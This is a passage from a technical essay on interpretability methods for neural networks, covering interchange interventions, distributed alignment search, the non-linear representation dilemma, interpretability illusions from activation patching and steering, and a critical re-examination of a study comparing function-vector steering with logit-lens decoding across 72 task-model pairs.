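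Every swap produces the output the hypothesis predicts. The output depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, which are 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. After a swap, one sum comes from the source and the other from the base, just as B₁ and B₂ do. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, so the hypothesis makes 256 correct predictions for swaps of B₁ alone.

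The correspondence also omits details that don't affect the answer. It gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first two units the same meaning because the answer depends on whether the objects differ, not on which is larger. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect this merging of values to proportionality.

### Scoring a hypothesis

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

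IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / swaps tested.

If the source is always the same as the base, the score is ordinary accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means each possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

A score below 1 has to be interpreted against a baseline. In the equality network, a swap that changes nothing still agrees with the algorithm half the time, because the base and the source have the same value of B₁ in half of all combinations. A researcher who wrongly matched B₁ to h₁ alone would score 11/16, or 69 percent, which is well above this baseline even though the hypothesis leaves out half of the relevant units.

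### Learning which directions to swap

A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this matters with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

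The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. If the base input (p, q) is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), the algorithm outputs "true" when p is taken from the source. But copying h₁ from the source changes the base's (h₁, h₂) to (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The swap fails because h₁ mixes p with q. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

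Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, d.
2. Compute z = Rh for the base and the source, where R is a rotation matrix. Replace the first d entries of the base's z with the source's, then rotate back.
3. Let the network continue, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap.
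4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the answers agree more often, leaving the network's weights alone.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. An alignment map is a function that matches parts of an activation to variables, and R is the simplest common kind. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the original method to also learn how many dimensions to swap.

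Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the equality task, with random vectors as the objects. DAS matched the network's first layer to the two-equalities algorithm with an IIA of 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for a search over groups of individual units. Both figures are the best of three runs, on the swaps used for training. They also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in one step. Its answers are always the same as those of the two-equalities algorithm, so ordinary behavior could not distinguish the two, but its IIA was only about 50 percent.

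They also tested the language model BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "someone in a taxi" implies "someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for negation, much like a and s in the two-number network. DAS found a perfect match for this algorithm at layer 9.

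The researchers then used a second rotation to look for smaller parts inside the "implies" subspace. It split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent. BERT apparently kept the two words there, and copying both words also copies whether one implies the other. A perfect score for the whole subspace therefore could not show whether it held the relation or just the two words. The same check failed on the equality network, with a score of about 50 percent, which is evidence that its subspace held the relation itself.

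As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the equality task no better than chance. The search couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers see the control as a check that DAS can't create new behavior out of random structure. But the increase also shows that the search for a rotation can find usable structure in a network that computes nothing useful, if the hidden layer has enough dimensions.

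### A second algorithm in the same network

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another algorithm for the equality task:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0,
D₂ = 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, otherwise 0,
C = D₂.

This algorithm works out the answer in one step from all four objects and copies it to the output. It also computes D₁, but never uses it. We can translate between the algorithms without losing information, because B₁ = D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂. In terms of D₁ and D₂, setting B₁ to 1 means setting D₁ to 1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ = A₄".

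The translation also works in reverse, so the second algorithm fits the ReLU network too. With the same base (1, 1, 1, 1) and source (1, 0, 1, 1), swapping only D₁ sets it to 0 and leaves D₂ at 1, so the algorithm still answers "yes". In the network, this combination means both pairs differ, so the researcher has to change the hidden units from (0, 0, 0, 0) to something like (1, 0, 1, 0). The network then answers "yes", as predicted. Swapping only D₂ means the first pair matches and the second differs, so the hidden units become (0, 0, 1, 0) and the network answers "no", also as predicted.

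Changing h₁ and h₂ changes one variable in the first algorithm but two in the second, where a researcher who wants to change D₁ alone must change both pairs of units together. Most of us would say that the network really compares each pair and then compares the results. That seems right, but we are relying on the first correspondence being simpler, and the definition of causal abstraction includes no criterion of simplicity.

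### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this problem extends. They allow any alignment map that is one-to-one, so that a researcher can always convert back from z to the activation. They then make five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs:** someone could list all the inputs in order, as with strings of text or digital images.
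2. **No lost information:** different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. **Enough room:** the network has at least one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare unit in every layer.
5. **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for *any* algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map makes every swap match.

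The proof builds the map one layer at a time, and a layer with one variable is enough to show how. If we number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can choose the map so that input n has z = (n, n), because no two inputs have the same activation. The first entry is assigned to the variable and the second is left over. With input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source, swapping the first entry gives (7, 3), a pair that no ordinary input produces.

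This pair is enough to work out the algorithm's answer, which uses the variable's value from input 7 and everything else from input 3. Since no ordinary input produces (7, 3), the mathematician can choose which activation it converts back to, and picks an unused one that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are uncountably many, so an unused one is always available. Without a swap, converting to z and back returns the original activation, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

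The map is in effect a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to distinguish its inputs and have an activation for each answer.

Much depends on the second assumption, and the small equality network violates it. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both produce (0, 0, 0, 0) at its first hidden layer. Consider the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. If we swap that identity from (0, 0, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), the algorithm compares a differing pair with a matching pair and outputs "no". But the network's two activations are identical, so swapping between them changes nothing, and the network still outputs "yes". The hypothesis is therefore false of this layer under any map. More generally, we can rule out some algorithms when a network discards information.

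Transformers, however, seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed something similar in their proof about probing BERT. In both cases, a network that preserves all the information in its input passes a test that places no limit on the decoder or the map.

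Philosophers had already argued for weaker versions of this result. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires *some* mapping from physical states to computational states. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The new theorem is stronger because the mapping it constructs preserves causal relations, at least for every swap between inputs.

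### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether the maps that the theorem says exist can be found in practice. They repeated the equality experiment with nonlinear maps built from neural networks that can be run exactly in reverse. With the linear maps used in the earlier work, IIA fell sharply by the third layer, which suggested that the two equalities were available only in the first layer. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. The most complex map still scored over 80 percent on an untrained version of the network.

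The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose the name that hasn't just been repeated. Only the two largest models had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the researchers reached an IIA of 100 percent on *randomly initialized* models of every size. The small trained models scored somewhat lower, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

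These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A map can't correct a random model's ordinary answers, because converting an activation to z and back changes nothing. But after a swap, the map determines the new activation, and training can adjust the map so that this activation leads to the right name. If a network fails the task but gives the right answer after nearly every swap, the map must be contributing a good deal. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps may learn part of the task too.

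### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which generally can't act as lookup tables. This gives sensible results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the names task around training step 3,000. IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training, whereas IIA with an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout.

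But the restriction assumes that networks store each variable in a linear subspace, where a linear decoder could find it. If that assumption is wrong, the search may miss a variable that the network uses. The restriction corresponds to choosing linear probes as the family of decoders in the theory of usable information, so a claim like "the network computes B₁ here" depends partly on the decodability standard, even though the experiment is an intervention.

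The assumption has fairly good support in language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and in 2025 they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model. But some smaller recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude.

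Even so, linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model in which one number records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but later layers don't use that number. The activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each.

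We can also describe the same activation by the pair (g, n − g), since the conversion from (g, n) is an invertible linear map. "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying the first entry from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model writes "are". The swap held n − g fixed, so changing g also changed n, and the change in n alone changed the verb. A reader who saw only the result could wrongly conclude that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. If the map had to be a rotation, the swap could raise n only to 0 in this example, but if the values of g were −2 and 2, a rotation of 45 degrees would raise n to 1.

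The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. A plausible hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably produce this change, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions could.

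When they moved activations around that two-dimensional plane, one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. Deleting the plane reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and deleting random planes had almost no effect. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the plane seems to play little part in how Llama normally adds. A linear restriction therefore rules out the lookup table in the theorem but not every spurious match.

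### Counting the map's complexity

We could instead allow any map but penalize complexity. As Pythia's training went on, simpler maps could reach a perfect score. A map with eight layers was enough for a random model, while one or two layers were eventually enough for the trained one. Training seems to have moved something from the map into the network.

Sutter and colleagues find this intuition appealing but can't turn it into a rule. They compare the problem to the debate over probes, in which nobody settled how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Following Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, we could take a map's IIA on the model being studied and subtract the IIA that the same kind of map reaches on a random model. For the eight-layer map, the difference would be about zero, because its IIA was nearly perfect on both models. This comparison would expose the worst cases without requiring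 representations to be linear.

Counting the layers needed to compute a function doesn't give us a general measure of complexity, because a different network design could reverse which functions rank as simple. A function that is simple for the later layers of a transformer may take many layers of a reversible network to imitate. To justify one measure over another, a researcher has to say which kinds of encoding a network is likely to use. This is a weaker assumption than linearity, but it is still an assumption about how the network stores content.

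### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with no limit on the maps, every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm for its task. They see nothing wrong with such a match on a purely interventionist view, since we can use the map to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every match is a good explanation, because we usually also want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

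Suppose a child solves the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child is using the two-equalities algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would suggest that B₂ stood for at most "same expression", not sameness in general.

Some evidence suggests that this requirement works. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different ones, IIA was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict when a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls within a range might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

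However, testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, because the nonlinear maps generalized to such examples even on random models. Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reassured by how hard the spurious maps were to learn. They were hard to learn for the algorithm that stores the first object, which stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, but not for the algorithms that reached near-perfect scores.

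Generalization also helps in deciding whether a network has made an error. A network might follow the two-equalities algorithm except that it treats one particular differing pair as a match. The two-equalities algorithm would then score slightly below 100 percent, while a second algorithm with the mistake written into it would score 100. The network *misrepresents* the pair only under the first algorithm, and misrepresentation is one of Harding's criteria for representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance because simpler algorithms tend to be more useful for prediction.

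Of the three replies, this one assumes the least about encoding, since it allows any format that transfers. However, a single rule for identifying a variable must also work on names or currencies that the researcher didn't use to find it. This resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, so the reply includes part of the decodability standard in a form that an experiment can test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may use the algorithm even though the researcher has mapped it poorly onto the activations.

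A perfect score also implies decodability in another way, because the rest of the network can act as the decoder. In the equality network, a researcher can read the value of B₁ for any source by putting the source's h₁ and h₂ into the base (1, 1, 1, 1). The output will be "yes" exactly when the source's first pair matches.

We could apply the same idea to the capitals vector by hypothesizing that the model has one variable for the task and another for the country. Swapping the task from a prompt about currencies into a prompt about Japan's capital should then produce "yen", and similar swaps should work for many tasks and countries. If they did, inserting an activation's task part into a fixed prompt would show which task it represented, even if the output matrix turned it into meaningless fragments. Nadaf's steering results don't settle this, because steering adds a vector instead of replacing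 one task with another.

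## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not normally use

If swapping the task part of an activation made a model answer "yen" to a question about Japan's capital, we would know that this part can control the task. But the model might still never use it that way in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

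### An effect made from two inert parts

Suppose the state at some layer is (c, d). The number c is 1 for prompts with a certain property and −1 for prompts without it, but no later layer uses c. The output equals d, which is 0 for every prompt. The layer therefore contributes nothing to how the model handles the property.

A researcher takes a source prompt in state (1, 0) and a target prompt in state (−1, 0), and replaces the target's value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with the source's. The source's value is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the target's state, which becomes (0, 1). The output goes from 0 to 1, as it would if the direction carried the property.

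| Part swapped into (−1, 0) | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| c | (1, 0) | 0 |
| d | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction works because c differs between the two prompts and d affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call c causally disconnected, d dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion. The diagonal direction does cause the output to change, in Woodward's sense, but it is a mistake to infer that the model uses that direction to carry the property. Distributed alignment search can easily lead to this mistake because it looks for whichever direction best produces the desired output.

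### The names task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using a names task like the one Sutter and colleagues gave to Pythia. Each prompt introduces two people and then repeats one of their names, for example as the person giving a present, and the model should continue with the other name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the component along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

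They measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 percent leaves no preference on average, and 200 percent would reverse it completely. In the MLP, they split the learned direction into a part that affects the MLP's output and a part that doesn't, which is possible because the output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream, they instead split the direction by what three of the copying heads read, because later layers together read every direction.

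| Swapped part | MLP: preference lost (%) | MLP: answers flipped (%) | Residual stream: preference lost (%) | Residual stream: answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed a component that cannot influence the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This worked even better than the direction from the real MLP, so the effect is poor evidence about what the layer learned.

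They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to an intervention of this kind. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label "illusion". It argues that ordinary inputs produce activations that vary in directions the next matrix ignores. A good representation may therefore lie partly in those directions, and removing that part makes the test unfair.

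Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-number network from the original paper, which turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Both sides agree that h₃ carries the input. Replacing h₃ for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But the part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

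Their calculation leaves that part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as they note the original code did, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test, but so does the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output reads only one direction here, so the readable part of almost any vector points along it. The example therefore shows that the test can accept bad directions, not that it rejects good ones. In GPT-2 the MLP's output matrix can read up to 768 dimensions, which gives the test more room to distinguish directions.

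Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that is right about 92 percent of the time, and they would have treated that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so halving the preference through one of them is substantial. For the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned nothing more general than "give the source's answer".

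The remaining dispute is over how to describe the MLP. It may take no part in the task, or it may contain two directions whose effects cancel, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do in the first table. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation implausible because it would have to occur in most MLPs between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as a real part of the network's causal structure. Either way, reversing the names in the prompt has little effect on the answer through this MLP.

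### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping along the two diagonal directions has effects of 1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of swapping the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that effects add up in this way, approximately, for any division of a state into perpendicular parts. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, the second diagonal's reduction in d only cancels the first's increase, so Tanyel and Ayvaz do not count the second diagonal as a separate mechanism. This supports Makelov and colleagues' description of the MLP.

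Training tends to select such parts when it rewards larger effects. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole final state before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. A direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained with the usual loss for distributed alignment search moved the answer three times as far as either change. When they changed only the loss, to target the effect of changing the whole input, the learned directions came close to that effect across fourteen models. Even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 looks somewhat inflated by this standard, since the direction removed 140.7 percent of the preference and the whole state removed 123.6 percent.

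### States that natural inputs do not produce

Activating d is one way to put a model in a state that its inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures how common this is for three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. In Llama-based models, all three produced states whose distance from natural states exceeded the study's baseline distance between natural samples.

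Copying part of one natural state into another is likely to produce a state outside the natural range, for simple geometric reasons. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the center and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every state that such copying can produce.

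Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under assumptions they consider practical that almost surely no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. This is less alarming than it sounds, because all possible prompts can be listed while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny random nudge would almost surely produce a state that no prompt can. The distance between the edited state and natural ones matters more, as does whether later layers respond to the difference.

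Some divergence is harmless. Swapping h₃ in the three-number network produces (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal, but the output ignores h₁. The divergence study also gives an example of harm. A layer receives four numbers and computes

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The answer is A if the sum of the three is positive and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through u₁ and 0.5 through u₂. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), score 0. No natural state activates u₃.

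The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state activates only u₃ and gives a score of 0.5, which matches the score of a natural A. Adding it to the second B state gives a score of 0.25 through u₁, an ordinary route. The same steering vector works in two ways, and we can't tell which from the scores. In an extended version of the network, the hidden route through u₃ also makes the model give a third answer in some contexts where it normally wouldn't.

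To reduce divergence, the study trains the alignment with a loss that pulls each edited state toward the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this loss reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on this loss alone reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 percent either way, and the alignment transferred better to new classes.

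The study acknowledges that an edit that stays closer to natural states can still use a hidden route. An average of natural states may not behave like a natural state. In the four-number example, the average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network answers B.

### Steering at its natural size

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether function vectors recreate the state that worked examples normally produce. It compares prompts whose examples had correct answers with prompts whose answers were shuffled. As a reference, the researchers ran the shuffled prompt but replaced its final-token state with the correct prompt's at a chosen layer and every later one.

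| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense (% of reference effect) | Llama, English to Spanish (% of reference effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct prompt's state, at this layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states. They evidently do not work by restoring the natural state at that layer. The correct state may fail there because later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues chose one task per model for its strong steering effect, so we can't tell how common the pattern is.

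They also found an edit that worked by a route the model normally uses. They trained models to track a changing state and write it down after each move, then altered the internal representation of one written state but left the text unchanged. In the main model, the next state followed from the altered one in 80 percent of cases on one version of the task and 91 percent on the other, against about 2 percent for control edits of the same rank. When they changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match.

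At strength 1, Nadaf's capitals vector equals the average natural difference between prompts with and without examples, so success at that strength would be better evidence about ordinary runs than success at strength 5.

### Swapping the whole state

A researcher can avoid the two-number illusion by swapping the whole state, but then a successful swap shows much less. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason step by step about problems with several candidate answers. They took the layer-20 state from just before the model named one candidate and inserted it just before the model would have named another. The model then named the first candidate 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when they inserted a state from a random position and 0.3 percent when they inserted noise of matched size.

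The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the state came from. But Han and colleagues point out that success is "close to expected", because the state just before a word must carry whatever later layers need to produce that word. The swap does not isolate a variable for the model's decision. The eventual answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases with the swap and 0.3 percent without it.

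Replacing the states at every position of a layer is guaranteed to succeed, because all later computation, including the output, is then the same as in the source run. Swapping only some positions can create an unnatural mixture of states from the two runs. In Pythia-410m, swapping the states at two words moved a sentiment judgment about 1.2 times as far as changing the whole input did.

Han and colleagues also tried steering along the direction that most increased their probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They had decided in advance that the test would count only if the method could change the answer when applied where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they recorded the result as uninterpretable. Without that check, they could easily have taken the failure as evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

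### Checking the route

Measuring an edit's size is not enough to tell whether it stays within the model's natural range. In the two-number example, the edit (1, 1) is shorter than the natural change (2, 0), and the edited state (0, 1) is as long as the natural ones. The only sign of a problem is that d is 1 when it should be 0. Researchers therefore need to compare edited and natural values along the directions that later layers read. Where natural states lie along a curve, researchers can also steer along that curve instead of in a straight line, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

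Researchers can expose a hidden route by testing parts separately. They can compare a direction with the whole state, remove the part that the next matrix maps to zero, and look for units that become active only after the edit. In the four-number network, this last check would identify u₃.

Researchers also need to know whether the edit damages the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models capability as declining when steering pushes activations farther from natural states. A score that compares only two possible answers can miss this decline, so researchers should also test fluency and unrelated tasks. Comparisons with vectors of equal length that point in other directions help show whether the effect is specific. In Shih and colleagues' Llama experiment, the function vector produced 82.4 percent of the reference effect, while the alternatives produced at most 8.5 percent. In Qwen, three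 alternatives, including one taken from a different task, produced 61 to 67 percent, more than the function vector itself.

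## Steering and decoding measured in the same models

Steering studies and probing studies usually use different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing their results can't show how often control occurs without readability, or the reverse. Finding that out requires measuring both in the same model on the same task. The largest study to do so is the one that produced the capitals vector.

### Seventy-two comparisons

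Function vectors make a model do a task without worked examples. Todd and colleagues built theirs from a few chosen attention heads, and found that knowing the words a vector decodes to is not enough to construct a working one. Nadaf's method, the difference of means between prompts with and without examples, is easier to compute but may include other differences between the prompts, such as length.

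Nadaf expected to find tasks in which the model held a readable answer that steering could not bring out. The study covered twelve tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses, the colors of objects and the first letters of words. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which makes 72 combinations of task and model. Each combination got two scores:

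- **Steering:** how often the steered model gave the right answer, at the best layer and strength.
- **Decoding:** how often the logit lens, applied to the unsteered model, had the first token of the right answer in its top ten, at the best layer.

Any score above 10 percent counted as a success.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

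The ten cases in the lower left are the opposite of what Nadaf expected, and they include capitals in the base Llama model. The largest gap was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where steering scored 96.0 percent and decoding scored 4.7 percent.

### Checking the counts

Nadaf states that the steering score is an average over eight prompt wordings, but the counts in the table match the best wording. With averages, the counts are 53 for both, 9 for steering only, 8 for decoding only and 2 for neither, so the two kinds of mismatch are about equally common. The published counts are probably fairer, because the lens scores also seem to come from single wordings (every score for capitals is a whole number of countries out of 90). Still, the published contrast between ten and three is weak evidence, because averaging the steering scores can remove it.

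The three reverse cases contradict the paper's further claim that steering matches or beats the lens for every task on every model. In the paper's full results, the lens score is higher in 12 of the 72 cases, even with the best wording for steering. Six of these involve rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. For that task, Nadaf replaced the usual lens score with a test of whether the activation pointed toward positive or negative words, which random guessing would pass half the time. The other six are in Mistral. In the base model, for example, the lens had the right Spanish translation in its top ten for every word, while steering produced it 92 percent of the time.

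Elsewhere the paper counts 14 gaps instead of ten. The four extra gaps are probably cases of sentiment rewriting, scored by its first word like the other tasks. Nadaf names that task among the gaps in Gemma, and moving it out of the "readable" row in five of the six models would account for the change in every total. The paper uses the larger count when it reports that 13 of 14 gaps remained with a tuned lens, a readout that first translates an activation into the output format. Without the four extra cases, nine of ten remained.

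### How much the stronger decoders could have found

The tuned lens in this study was much weaker than the usual one. It only rescaled and shifted each number in the activation separately:

hᵢ → (1 + δᵢ)hᵢ + bᵢ.

The decoder could not move information from one coordinate to another, as a full tuned lens can. Nadaf describes this restriction as conservative and says it makes a failure to decode stronger evidence. This seems backwards, because the result rules out differences in scale and offset as the explanation for the gaps but does not rule out a rotation.

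Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units on the unsteered activations, holding out a fifth of the inputs for testing. He also trained a control probe on shuffled answers, as in Hewitt and Liang's method. A gap counted as closed if the real probe scored at least 10 percent and beat the control by at least 5 points. For all the scores below except steering, a prediction counts as correct if the right answer is anywhere in the top ten.

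| Model and task | Steering (%) | Logit lens (%) | Real probe (%) | Control probe (%) | Gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 88 | 5.6 | 39.6 | 12.5 | yes |
| Llama base, categories of things | 40 | 2.3 | 44.1 | 18.4 | yes |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 96 | 4.7 | 49.3 | 30.9 | yes |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 100 | 8.1 | 91.2 | 34.6 | yes |
| Mistral instruct, capitals | 54 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | yes |
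| Llama base, first letters | 46 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 30.9 | no |
| Llama base, colors | 48 | 2.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | no |
| Gemma instruct, colors | 90 | 5.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | no |
| Mistral instruct, colors | 88 | 7.1 | 88.2 | 98.5 | no |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 44 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 | no |

Nadaf calls the five remaining gaps the strongest form of the result, but three of them are on color tasks, and the color test could hardly have detected anything. It has only about eight possible answers, so a probe that lists common colors regardless of the object will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The control probe for Mistral scored 98.5 percent, so even a perfect probe would have beaten it by only 1.5 points. Scoring only the top answer would have been a much better test.

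The synonym result is also weak because the probe learned its answer words from scratch, so it could hardly produce a word that never appeared as an answer in training. Most synonyms and capitals answer only one question, so holding out that question also removes its answer from training. This probably explains why the probe got no capitals right in the base Gemma model, even though the logit lens had the right capital in its top ten 93.3 percent of the time.

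The same problem makes the success with capitals in Llama less convincing. With 18 countries (a fifth of 90), 39.6 percent against 12.5 percent is roughly seven countries against two. The probe may have got those seven right mainly because their capitals begin with the same tokens as capitals in the training set. The first-letter result in Gemma is much more convincing, because every letter can appear often in training and the margin over the control is 57 points.

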